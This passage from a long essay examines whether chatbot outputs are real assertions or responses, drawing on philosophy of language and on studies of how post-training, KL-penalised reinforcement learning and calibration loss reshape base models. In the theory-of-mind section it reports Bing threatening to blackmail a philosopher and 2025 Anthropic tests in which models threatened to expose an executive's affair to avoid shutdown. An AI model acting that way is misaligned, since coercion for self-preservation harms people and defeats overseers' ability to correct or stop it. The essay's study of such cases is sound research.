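- The producer is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the producer.

Chatbots meet the first condition, because users learn how far to trust them. Some may meet the second, because human judgements of their credibility shape their behaviour during training. According to Butlin and Viebahn, chatbots fail the third because they have no interests. To have interests, a system would probably need to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings.

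They defend the third condition with the example of a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions, yet it seems absurd to say that it makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it. Williams and Bayne agree that this seems absurd, but they think the reason is that the thermometer cannot defend a reading, give reasons for it or switch from stating to joking. The more of these abilities one adds, they think, the less absurd it becomes to say that the thermometer comes close to asserting. If Williams and Bayne are right, the example doesn't show that the thermometer fails to make assertions because it lacks interests.

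Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also connects assertion with moral standing. People normally pass on knowledge by cooperating, and a cooperative speaker respects the listener by giving proper weight to the listener's goals and acting accordingly. Almotahari argues that this kind of respect demands respect in return, and that because people don't owe it to present-day language models, the models can't have it for people and so can't assert. The weak point is the premise that respect demands respect in return. Training might give a model a stable tendency to weigh a user's goals, and someone who thinks the model has no interests could accept this and still deny owing it anything.

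### The argument that outputs have no meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, make a broader claim. If they are right, a chatbot's sentences don't literally say anything, so the question whether they are assertions hardly arises. Their argument has two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and other attitudes.
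2. Language models cannot have the right attitudes.

The argument for the first premise uses examples of ambiguous words. Suppose a piece of sports equipment is stuck in a window. Everyone else can see what it is, but Sita thinks it is the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would judge that she has said something false, although the sentence would be true on the other reading. Her intention seems to determine which reading counts. The same holds for pronouns that could refer to either of two people, and for "tall", which means something different for a five-year-old than for an adult.

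Not every word is ambiguous, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye add a general argument. Sounds and marks get their meaning only from conventions, and the same marks could belong to any number of conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain, so a speaker has to be using one set of conventions rather than the other. The attitudes this requires can be implicit, so a child can have them without being able to say what a convention is.

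They give several reasons for the second premise. Tokens often don't match units of meaning, and "bat" receives the same vector, or list of numbers, whether it is an animal or a piece of equipment. Engineers use the same kind of network for proteins and brain scans, so nothing in the network's design identifies its data as language. Developers train the model to predict tokens "from start to finish", so any beliefs it has would be about tokens. Sampling can also produce inconsistent answers to the same question.

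Two of these reasons rest on a mistaken or outdated picture of the models. The vector for "bat" is the same in every context only when it enters the network. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) explains that a transformer then replaces each vector with one that reflects the surrounding words, so it can treat a river "bank" and a financial "bank" differently. Developers also don't train current assistants only to predict the tokens of existing text, since they use reinforcement learning, which rewards whole attempts at a task.

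Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that even the revised vectors have endless possible interpretations. But so do patterns of activity in a brain. On their own account, an implicit belief consists of inner states that correspond systematically to what the belief is about, and an implicit intention consists of a link from such states to what the speaker says. Williams and Bayne describe evidence for something similar in language models. In two Llama models, researchers found directions in the network's activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along those directions, the models treated false statements as true, and vice versa. This falls short of showing that the models have intentions, but it makes the second premise a question for experiments. (Some philosophers also hold that a system has beliefs whenever attributing them explains its behaviour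 well enough.)

The main reply to the first premise is that words can take their meaning from a shared language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a version by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen. In this version, Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Peano until an unreliable web page tells her that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. In fact Gödel proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false, yet she has still said something about Peano because she picked up the name from people who use it for him. A language model learns the name from texts those people wrote, so perhaps its uses of the name refer to him too.

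Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, and who therefore isn't talking about the emperor when using the name. The example shows that an intention can break the link with earlier uses, but it is less clear that maintaining the link requires one.

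Grindrod defends the shared-language reply by separating how words get their content from how mental states get theirs. Words depend on a language that already exists, and a model that lacks the right mental states may still use that language meaningfully. Grindrod also applies an account by the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which a name stays tied to its bearer through the knowledge of people who know the bearer. On this account, a model can use names that other people keep in circulation, but it cannot be one of the people whose knowledge maintains that tie.

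*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes a case between Lucy's and a chatbot's. A bank has two customers named Samuel, a father and his son, and sends automated messages that use the name. Each message refers to the right Samuel because the programmers and employees intend the system to work that way, even if nobody is thinking of either customer. So the intention that fixes a meaning doesn't have to belong to whatever produces the words. But the essay denies that ChatGPT connects names to their bearers through chains of communication. An open-ended chatbot also has no customer record to determine which Samuel its output refers to.

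A photocopy has meaning even though the photocopier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this because a copier preserves the meaning of an existing text. They argue that a language model is sensitive only to statistical patterns. If people had used the same sentences with very different meanings, training would have produced the same weights and the same outputs. This is true, but a photocopier would fail the same test, since it would make the same copy whatever the author had meant. A better reason to doubt the comparison between models and photocopiers is that a model composes new sentences, so there is often no original whose meaning it could preserve.

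The shared-language reply seems good enough for ordinary, conventional meaning, but it doesn't show that a model means anything by its words. Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, chatbots can still respond in the conversational sense. On their account, readers give outputs an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them, and readers can still check whether an output understood this way fits the question. A user who asks whether any mammals can fly, and reads that a bat is a mammal with the ability to fly, will naturally take "bat" to mean the animal, because the sentence answers the question only on that reading.

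### Speech acts and other people's minds

Some philosophers accept that the words have a meaning and deny only that the model does anything with them. Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, grants that a model can produce the sentence "It is raining" with its usual meaning, and takes no position on whether models have intentions of any sort. The argument is that they can't have intentions about mental states:

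1. A system that learns only from statistical associations cannot come to understand causes.
2. To understand minds, one has to understand causes, because a theory of mind is a theory of how beliefs, desires and other mental states cause behaviour.
3. To perform a speech act, one has to understand minds, because a speaker intends the listener to form a belief by recognising that very intention.

The first premise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia in Spain for the years 1600 to 1836. The probability of rain on a given day was 71% higher if the church had prayed for rain in the previous month. One explanation is that prayer brings rain. A better one is that droughts lead people to pray and also tend to come before rain. The correlation fits both explanations, but they differ about what would happen if someone decided to pray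 for no such reason. In symbols,

$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{prayer}) > P(\text{rain})$$

does not imply

$$P(\text{rain} \mid do(\text{prayer})) > P(\text{rain})$$

where $do$ marks an intervention, something a person brings about from outside. Pearl holds that no amount of data of the first kind will settle questions of the second kind unless the learner starts with some assumptions about causes.

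This may be true of rainfall records, but text contains explanations, reports of experiments and plain statements about what causes what, including one that drought explains the prayers in Murcia. Tiehen cites a 2023 Amstat News interview, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, for the claim that the limit applies to language models. The LessWrong post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* presents the same interview as a partial retraction. Tiehen acknowledges that other researchers dispute Pearl's claim and aims to show what follows if it is right.

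The premise also fits poorly with how developers now train models. In reinforcement learning, a model may change a line of code, run the tests and get a reward that depends on the result. The change is an intervention, and the model learns partly from its effect. Even if the premise holds for base models, it doesn't obviously hold for models trained this way.

The second premise is a leading view in psychology, but Tiehen sets aside a rival view, that people understand others by using their own minds to simulate them. There is also evidence from tests, including a study Tiehen describes in which GPT-4 answered 93% of sixth-order questions correctly (questions about what one person knows that another believes that a third wants, and so on), compared with 82% for people. Tiehen replies that people have to infer mental states because nobody can see them, whereas the words for mental states appear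 in the text. A model could learn how "pain" and "crying" go together in text without learning that pain causes crying.

Tiehen then names behaviour that would count against the argument. A system that really understood minds would constantly use this understanding to get what it wanted, by lying, pleading, bargaining or making threats. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing told a philosopher that it could blackmail and ruin him, but it never followed up. Tiehen grants that research on models that appear to deceive their developers is relevant, but finds the evidence as a whole underwhelming. Tests that Anthropic published in 2025 provide stronger evidence. Models in a simulated company threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. The researchers had built the scenario to invite such behaviour, but unlike Bing's threats, these served a goal.

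*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test. A persuader had to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals by deciding which facts to reveal. Revealing everything would have led the target to the wrong proposal. In one condition the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted, and in the other it had to find out. When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, OpenAI's o3 excelled in the first condition and did no better than chance in the second. Human persuaders did moderately well in both. With human targets, o3 beat the human persuaders, significantly so when it could see what the target knew and wanted.

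The failure with the program fits Tiehen's view that models lack the kind of theory of mind people have. But the success with human targets weakens Tiehen's test. If a model can persuade people without working out what they think, a successful threat might not show that it understands minds either. Also, o3 is an old model by the standards of late 2026, so its failure to ask the right questions is weak evidence about what newer models can do.

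The third premise is the least secure. Tiehen accepts that it depends on a disputed theory of speech acts. On a rival theory, an assertion expresses the speaker's belief, and the speaker needs no thoughts about the listener's mind. Williams and Bayne point out that the theory behind the premise may set too high a standard even for adults, who in conversation often rely on cruder methods than reasoning about each other's intentions.

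### Speaking for someone else

Williams and Bayne see a dilemma about whether chatbots make assertions. Chatbots inform people, which is part of why they exist. They seem to state, ask, warn and pretend at different times, and they can often defend, explain or withdraw a statement. Anyone who flatly denies that they make assertions has to explain why they seem to, while anyone who says they do has to address doubts about their understanding, beliefs, intentions, grasp of other minds and relation to the norms of assertion.

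One proposal is that chatbots make assertions on someone else's behalf. The philosopher Philip Nickel compares a machine to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She says the words, but her father is responsible for the request. On this view, chatbot conversations could contain real speech acts even if the chatbot has no mind.

Williams and Bayne object that usually nobody plays the part of the father. When a general-purpose chatbot explains photosynthesis, no one at the company has seen the explanation or decided to stand behind it. The idea works better for a police department that issues traffic fines through an AI system and endorses all of them. Williams and Bayne also take up Butlin and Viebahn's distinction between script readers and spokespeople. Someone who reads out another person's script only conveys that person's assertion. A spokesperson who chooses the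 words makes an assertion about what the other person thinks, and so needs all the abilities that assertion requires. Chatbots do too much to be script readers, and calling them spokespeople brings back every doubt the proposal was supposed to avoid.

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) argues that treating chatbots as proxies leaves nobody responsible for some of their speech acts. Löhr concludes that either chatbots don't really speak, or people need a broader notion of responsibility. A company can accept liability for what its chatbot tells customers without having asserted it.

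### Make-believe

The other possibility is that people pretend the outputs have meaning. Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but have a meaning within a game of make-believe. The chatbot is a prop, like a banana that stands in for a dagger on stage. The banana can serve as a dagger whatever the farmer intended, and cracks in a rock that happened to spell out a story could still entertain a reader.

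Mallory applies this to ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, reported that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of how easily normal people fall into delusion. Mallory thinks it more likely that she was playing along, much as people cry at films without believing that anyone has died.

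Make-believe can also teach people about the real world. If someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, the listener pretends that Italy is a boot and learns where Crotone is. In the same way, Mallory argues, a person can learn that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso by pretending that Siri has told them so. How much they should trust the answer depends on how reliable the system is, as with a measuring instrument.

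Williams and Bayne mainly object that, on this view, chatbots and calculators differ only in how well they support the game. They think the difference is deeper, because current chatbots have some of the internal states and abilities that assertion involves. Pretence also fits some uses better than others. It naturally describes a chat with a fictional pirate, but someone who follows a chatbot's instructions for repairing a boiler doesn't seem to be pretending.

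### How much of a mind a response needs

Williams and Bayne propose that assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who says "zoo!" when asked what she did today has some of the abilities an adult uses to make assertions. She partly understands the word, knows little about other minds and can learn from correction, though she has hardly any reputation to lose. They call this proto-assertion and think that current chatbots are capable of it, with a different mix of abilities. A chatbot may have a better grasp of many concepts than a toddler, for instance, but no interests at all.

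Calling a chatbot a proto-asserter fits the evidence better than simply saying that it does or doesn't make assertions, but it is less precise. Two people can agree on the label and still disagree about whether anyone should hold the chatbot to what it writes. The label is useful only if it comes with a list of which abilities the system has and how reliably it shows them.

A response in the causal or conversational sense doesn't require a mind. How much of a mind the speech-act sense requires depends on the theory. Butlin and Viebahn's requires interests, while Tiehen's requires thoughts about other people's beliefs. It also depends on the act. "I'm sorry I got that wrong" requires much more of the speaker than "Lima" does, though both can fit what a user has just written. *Beyond Bullshit* argues that chatbots can offer only rote apologies because they lack the capacities needed for a real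 one.

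## How post-training changes what follows a prompt

GPT-3 continued a request about the moon landing with more requests, while InstructGPT answered it. Post-training might have taught the network how to respond, or it might only have made a suitable answer the most likely of the many continuations the base model could already write. If post-training mostly selects among existing continuations, a tuned model and its base model should predict the same tokens for most of an answer once it has begun, and a small amount of training, or even badly designed training, should be enough to get responses.

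### How few token choices differ

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined how far base and chat models agree. They gave 1,000 requests to a chat version of Llama 2 and recorded its answers under greedy decoding. At every position in an answer, they then gave the base model the same context (the request and the answer so far) and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

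The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Across three pairs of models, only about 5% to 8% of tokens ranked below the top three. Most of these were stylistic or cautionary, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and the start of "Remember". In an answer about a Chihuahua, the base model also ranked the breed's name and the dog's weight and length first.

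Agreement also grew as an answer went on. After about five tokens, the chat model's choice was on average among the base model's top five. This is consistent with the opening of an answer indicating what kind of document it is. An untuned model given the opening "Thank you for asking! The" completed the answer fluently.

These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are in use. At each position, the base model continued the answer the chat model had written up to that point, so any departure from that answer did not carry over to the next position. Without the chat model's text to continue, base models often repeated the question, added questions of their own or supplied background.

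Lin and colleagues also tried to replace post-training with a prompt. Before each request, they put fixed instructions and three sample exchanges, with answers written in the style of ChatGPT. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b matched or beat their post-trained versions on a test of 1,000 requests. Post-training was much lighter in 2023, so this comparison is weak evidence about current assistants.

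### Training on answers without requests

Instruction tuning normally trains a network to estimate $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of an answer $y$ given a request $x$. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained on 1,030 answers and replaced every request with an empty string, so the network learned only $p(y)$, what good answers look like in general.

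The resulting models followed instructions anyway. Another language model compared their answers with those of an ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same network, so that 50% would mean equal quality. The researchers also trained networks on one narrow task at a time, this time with the requests included:

| Training | Llama-2-7B, win rate | OLMo-7B, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
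| Answers only | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A language model post-trained only on poems could write a recipe or a biography on request. It wrote in the style of its post-training data mainly when a request resembled that data. Post-training on chess games had little or no effect, so the result depends on the kind of data used.

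A test of untuned models suggests why training on answers alone was enough. Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model, given a request, assigned a higher probability to its answer than to the answer to a different request. The base version of Llama 2 did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. The base model could already match answers to requests, but it didn't produce them because it gave other text, such as another request, a higher probability.

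The result could have had a more ordinary explanation. Some answers begin by rephrasing the request, so training on them could still show the model how requests and answers are linked, but removing the rephrasing left OLMo's win rate almost unchanged. The models may also have seen sample conversations during pre-training, since developers increasingly include them. The researchers could not rule this out for Llama 2, but OLMo's developers had not intentionally included any.

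Even training was unnecessary. The researchers wrote three rules by hand: gradually raise the probability of ending the text, penalise repetition, and raise or lower the probabilities of 15 particular tokens, such as "I" and "should", by fixed amounts. When they multiplied the base Llama 2 model's probabilities by those from the rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons, ten times its usual rate.

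These results make it hard to maintain that post-training creates the link between requests and answers. But they don't show whether the tuned networks respond in the full sense. To do that, a network must also distinguish a request addressed to it from one inside a quotation or an email, and a win rate on ordinary requests doesn't measure that.

### Fine-tuning as conditioning

Marks and colleagues describe a stronger version of the selection account, in which fine-tuning is roughly the same as conditioning a probability distribution on evidence. The base model implicitly spreads its probability over many hypotheses about where a text comes from. Each training example makes the hypotheses that predicted it more probable and the others less probable.

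The bare question about Peru shows how quickly this could work. The odds that it came from a question-and-answer page were 3 to 7. Suppose an answer follows a bare question with probability 0.9 on such a page and 0.05 in a list of questions. One training example in which an answer follows multiplies the odds by 18, to about 7.7 to 1, and a second raises them to about 139 to 1. Training stores its effect in the weights, so it carries over to later conversations, unlike the effect of evidence in a prompt.

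On this view, training on a thousand answers or even a set of poems can be enough to make a model follow requests, because each example is evidence that the text is a document in which someone does what a request calls for. The view also offers an explanation of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault such as insecure code leads to malicious behaviour elsewhere.

If the view is right, a tuned model's output is still a continuation in the predictive sense, but drawn from a narrower set of documents than before post-training. The claim is testable because the base model and the training data together determine which documents those are. But gradient descent adjusts weights to reduce a loss, which doesn't guarantee that the result matches an update by Bayes' rule.

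### Rewards and the penalty for leaving the base model

Reinforcement learning has scores instead of example documents, so it seems to fit the conditioning view less well. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that a common form of it fits after all. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the network moves away from the base model. If $p_0$ is the base model's distribution over whole outputs and $r(y)$ the reward for output $y$, training looks for the distribution $p$ that maximises

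$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[r(y)] - b\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\ln (p(y)/p_0(y))$ over the network's outputs. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The number $b$ sets how strong the penalty is for moving away from $p_0$.

The best distribution is

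$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/b}$$

where $Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. To see why, substitute this into the objective, which becomes $J(p) = b \ln Z - b\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*)$. Since the divergence is never negative, $J$ is greatest when $p$ equals $p^*$. The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

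Suppose that there are only three possible outputs, and that B and C succeed while A fails:

| Output | Base probability | Reward | Optimum at $b = 1$ | Optimum at $b = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

At $b = 1$, the formula multiplies the probabilities of B and C by $e$, about 2.72, and divides everything by the new total of 1.69. At $b = 0.1$, it multiplies them by about 22,000, and A's probability falls to almost zero after rescaling. The result is nearly the same as conditioning the base model on success, which means discarding A and rescaling B and C to 0.3/0.4 and 0.1/0.4.

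In both columns B remains three times as probable as C. Without the penalty, the average reward is just the probability of B plus the probability of C, so a network that always writes B scores as well as one that keeps the ratio at 3 to 1. If C earned 1.01 instead of 1, the best unpenalised network would write C every time, whereas with $b = 0.1$ the ratio would only fall to about 2.7 to 1. Korbak and colleagues call this loss of variety "distribution collapse" and cite reports of it in translation, summarisation and code generation.

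The formula is only a partial guide to real assistants, because it describes the ideal end point of training, which a real run may never reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the network has moved a certain distance. Rewards also come in degrees, and a very small penalty hardly protects variety even when rewards are close. With $b = 0.001$ and a reward of 1.01 for C, C becomes more than 7,000 times as probable as B.

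A conditioned base model can also behave very differently from the base model. Suppose the base model solves some problem only once in a billion attempts. With $b = 0.04$, the formula raises the chance of success to almost 99%. The network's output no longer resembles any ordinary collection of documents, even though formally the network has only updated on evidence.

### Continuations that survive post-training

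Assistants sometimes go back to continuing documents. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat markers. It produced a closing quotation mark, several closing brackets and a block of settings for Python 3.12.7 instead of a poem. The model apparently treated the request as text in a Jupyter notebook, a file format that mixes code and notes, and completed the file.

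In that example the markers were missing, so one could say that nobody had addressed the Assistant. The markers were present in the second example, where a user's whole message was {prompt} and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the rest of a Python script that calls Anthropic's own interface. Such scripts often contain the labels for the human and the Assistant with {prompt} between them, as a placeholder for the real question. The labels that normally indicate a conversation were therefore also good evidence of a script like this. A chat template makes a response very likely but doesn't guarantee one.

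Both examples are single outputs, and the researchers don't report how often either occurs. In other cases, the tuned model does not continue the document. When a text, again without chat markers, contained a heading promising instructions for making anthrax, followed by a plausible first step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject. In a coin-flip test, its preferences also affected text in the user's turn. Researchers comparing the internal activity of base and tuned models found some features that appear only after post-training, often related to refusals or chat template markers. In one study, these made up less than 1% of the features. Marks and colleagues conclude that it is somewhat too strong to claim that fine-tuning is pure conditioning.

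### Lost calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 0.7. Pre-training encourages this, because the next-token loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token actually comes next. In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was highly calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and much less so afterwards.

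Later work has separated the possible causes. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They sorted answers into ten bands by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{N}\, \left|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

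where $n_m$ of the $N$ answers fall in band $m$, and $\mathrm{acc}_m$ and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ are the accuracy and average confidence there. The average error was 6% for the base models, 19% for the tuned models without a chat template and 22% with one. Most of the damage therefore comes from the change in weights, and the chat format adds a little.

The format matters more when a model has to judge an answer. The researchers put the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's and asked how likely it was to be correct. Confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn, although the researchers had supplied it both times.

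The reward formula predicts that training will make a network overconfident. Suppose a well-calibrated network gives answer A a 70% chance of being right and answer B a 30% chance. Over many such questions, A gets an average reward of 0.7 and B gets 0.3. With $b = 0.1$, the ratio of their probabilities becomes $(0.7/0.3) \times e^{4}$, or about 127 to 1, so the network writes A 99% of the time. The network has learned nothing new about the questions, but its probability for A now reflects the reward for writing A instead of estimating how likely A is to be right.

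This can't be the whole explanation, because supervised fine-tuning has no rewards and still damages calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that models were overconfident after instruction tuning, whichever dataset the developers had used. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared models built on Mistral-7B and found that preference training damaged calibration more than supervised fine-tuning did. It also found that base models lose calibration on mathematics, and tend to be underconfident, when they reason step by step before answering. So poor calibration doesn't by itself show that a model has stopped predicting documents.

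According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), standard training still has this effect, partly because most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score.

A related loss occurs when a request has several acceptable answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It chose A in all 200 attempts. It gave the right proportions when they asked it to describe the distribution. It gave 42 in 78% of attempts when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100.

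They then compared base and tuned models on five such tasks, measuring total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match with the target and 1 for no overlap. Tuning raised the average distance from 0.19 to 0.34 for a Llama model, from 0.20 to 0.45 for a Mistral model and from 0.20 to 0.54 for a Qwen model. For OLMo-2, whose developers released every stage, it rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. More pre-training on code left a Qwen model about as good at sampling as before.

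If a user asks once for a random number, 42 is an acceptable answer. A bias toward 42 shows up only across many separate conversations, so a reward that scores each answer separately cannot detect it. The result is evidence against the view that post-training simply conditions the base model, because conditioning would have kept the base model's proportions among acceptable answers. However, the base models were not good samplers either, and all of them failed on the two hardest tasks.

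### Writing the user's next message

A model that continued conversations as documents should be able to write either side. Shekkizhar and colleagues' test, in which 11 models answer a question and then write the user's next message, shows how poorly assistants do this. The table gives results for school mathematics problems:

| Model | Correct answers | Genuine follow-ups, temperature 0 | Genuine follow-ups, temperature 1 |
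|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 41.6% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.5% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.8% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.8% | 0.8% | 18.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 95.3% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Larger Qwen models solve far more problems but aren't consistently better at writing the user's side of a conversation. The type of question also matters. On graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-20b wrote a genuine follow-up 21% of the time at temperature 0 and 47% at temperature 1.

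The failures differ by model family. Across all five question sets at temperature 0, the Qwen models repeated an earlier message in 78.5% of cases, usually the original question. The gpt-oss models restated the assistant's answer in 70.2% of cases, and GLM-4.7 most often produced an assistant's planning notes. In these gpt-oss and GLM-4.7 failures, the model kept writing as the assistant even though the marker indicated the user's turn.

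The test counts a new question as a failure, though few people may reply to a correct solution of a school problem and many may ask something new instead. This hardly affects the results, because new questions made up less than 2% of the outputs in every family. A real user would also rarely send the same question again word for word.

The test does not show that post-training destroyed an ability, because Shekkizhar and colleagues did not test any models without post-training. The row labelled "Base" in one of their tables refers to an already post-trained Qwen3.5-2B before additional training. The developers may have trained mostly on single-exchange conversations, after which a user's turn always starts a new task.

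There is also evidence that the ability partly remains. When the researchers cut off the end of the assistant's answer, GLM-4.7's rate on mathematics rose from 1% to 55%, while Qwen3.5-27B's stayed at zero. GLM-4.7 wrote messages such as a request to finish the answer. Supervised training for collaborative conversation raised the small Qwen model's rate from 1% to 48% on one set of instructions, but reduced its accuracy in mathematics from 62.9% to 40.3%. Reinforcement learning for the same purpose had a smaller effect on the follow-ups and did not reduce accuracy.

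### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The evidence that post-training selects comes mostly from ordinary requests and light training. Since 2025, the dispute has been about reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which greatly improves mathematical reasoning. One side holds that this training elicits solutions the base model could already find. That side's main theoretical argument is that the network learns from its own attempts, so it gets no reward if it never produces a correct solution.

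The main evidence on this side comes from several 2025 studies, which found that base models catch up with their post-trained versions when both get many attempts. If a network solves a problem with probability $q$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1 - (1 - q)^k$, which is 92% for $q = 0.01$ and $k = 256$. But a correct final answer can be a lucky guess. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition often used for these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

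In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. To find the tokens responsible for the improvement, the researchers let the base model write the solutions but inserted the trained model's most probable token whenever it differed from the base model's. They did this at about 4% of positions, which raised accuracy to 18.4% and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

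Part of the gain came from the word "Alright". The trained model usually opened with "Alright, I have this problem", and forcing the base model to begin with that word raised its accuracy to 13.2%. The later replacements contributed more, and fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce their effect. So even if "Alright" selects a kind of document in which someone works carefully, much as "A:" selected a question-and-answer page, that would not explain most of the gain.

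The researchers also tested whether training only makes the base model's most probable solutions more probable. They sampled from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution, with the probability of each whole output raised to the fourth power. This improved results slightly on easier problems but did not consistently improve them on the AIME.

Changing four percent can be enough to alter the outcome. A strong chess player who corrected one move in 25 could turn a beginner's losing game into a win, and nobody would conclude that the beginner already knew how to play. In this experiment, the trained model chose the token to insert at each disagreement. When the researchers inserted the base model's most probable token instead, accuracy reached only 14.7%. The base model could continue from the right choices but didn't reliably make them itself.

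Training also seems to have made the model's outputs somewhat less varied. With 256 attempts at each problem, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model alone solved 61.4%.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes the other side of the dispute, arguing that reinforcement learning builds complex abilities by improving the simple steps they consist of. A network that gets each step right 60% of the time solves a ten-step problem about 0.6% of the time. If training on easier problems raises the rate for each step to 95%, it solves the ten-step problem about 60% of the time. This also answers the argument about missing rewards, since the network can train first on problems it sometimes solves and then on those it never solved before.

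Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether post-training teaches models new abilities. In one study, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training text. In another, small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the ability from scratch. Reinforcement learning can create abilities in principle, since networks that started with random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess without seeing any human games. Marks and colleagues expect post-training to teach more new abilities as developers scale it up, and an experiment on a network as small as Qwen3-4B can't show how much it already does.

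Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Raising a network's success rate from 0.6% to 60% is a large gain if ability means succeeding on the first attempt, but no gain if it means succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts.

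## Whether the output is the speech of a character

When a novelist writes a suspect's denial, the novelist adds a line to a manuscript and the suspect answers a detective. Many researchers describe chatbots in the same way. On this view, "Lima" can be both a continuation and a response, because the network continues a dialogue in which a character responds. Unlike the detective, the person asking a chatbot a question is real and will read the answer.

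If the output is a character's speech, facts about the character should help predict what the network writes in situations its developers never trained it for. If the description made no such predictions, it would be little more than a choice of words.

### Modelling whoever wrote the text

The computer scientist Jacob Andreas gave an early version of the idea in 2022. A text is easier to predict if one knows what its writer believes and wants. Andreas argued that a network can infer these beliefs and goals from the context and represent them internally, and that these representations can influence the text it produces much as a writer's own intentions would. The web as a whole has no consistent set of beliefs, but individual writers do, so a network trained on it can still write consistently once the context has narrowed down who the writer is.

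Marks and colleagues give an example in which the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a story. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants the job himself. In the model's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference. The model would be unlikely to write this without keeping track of what David wanted and what Linda didn't know.

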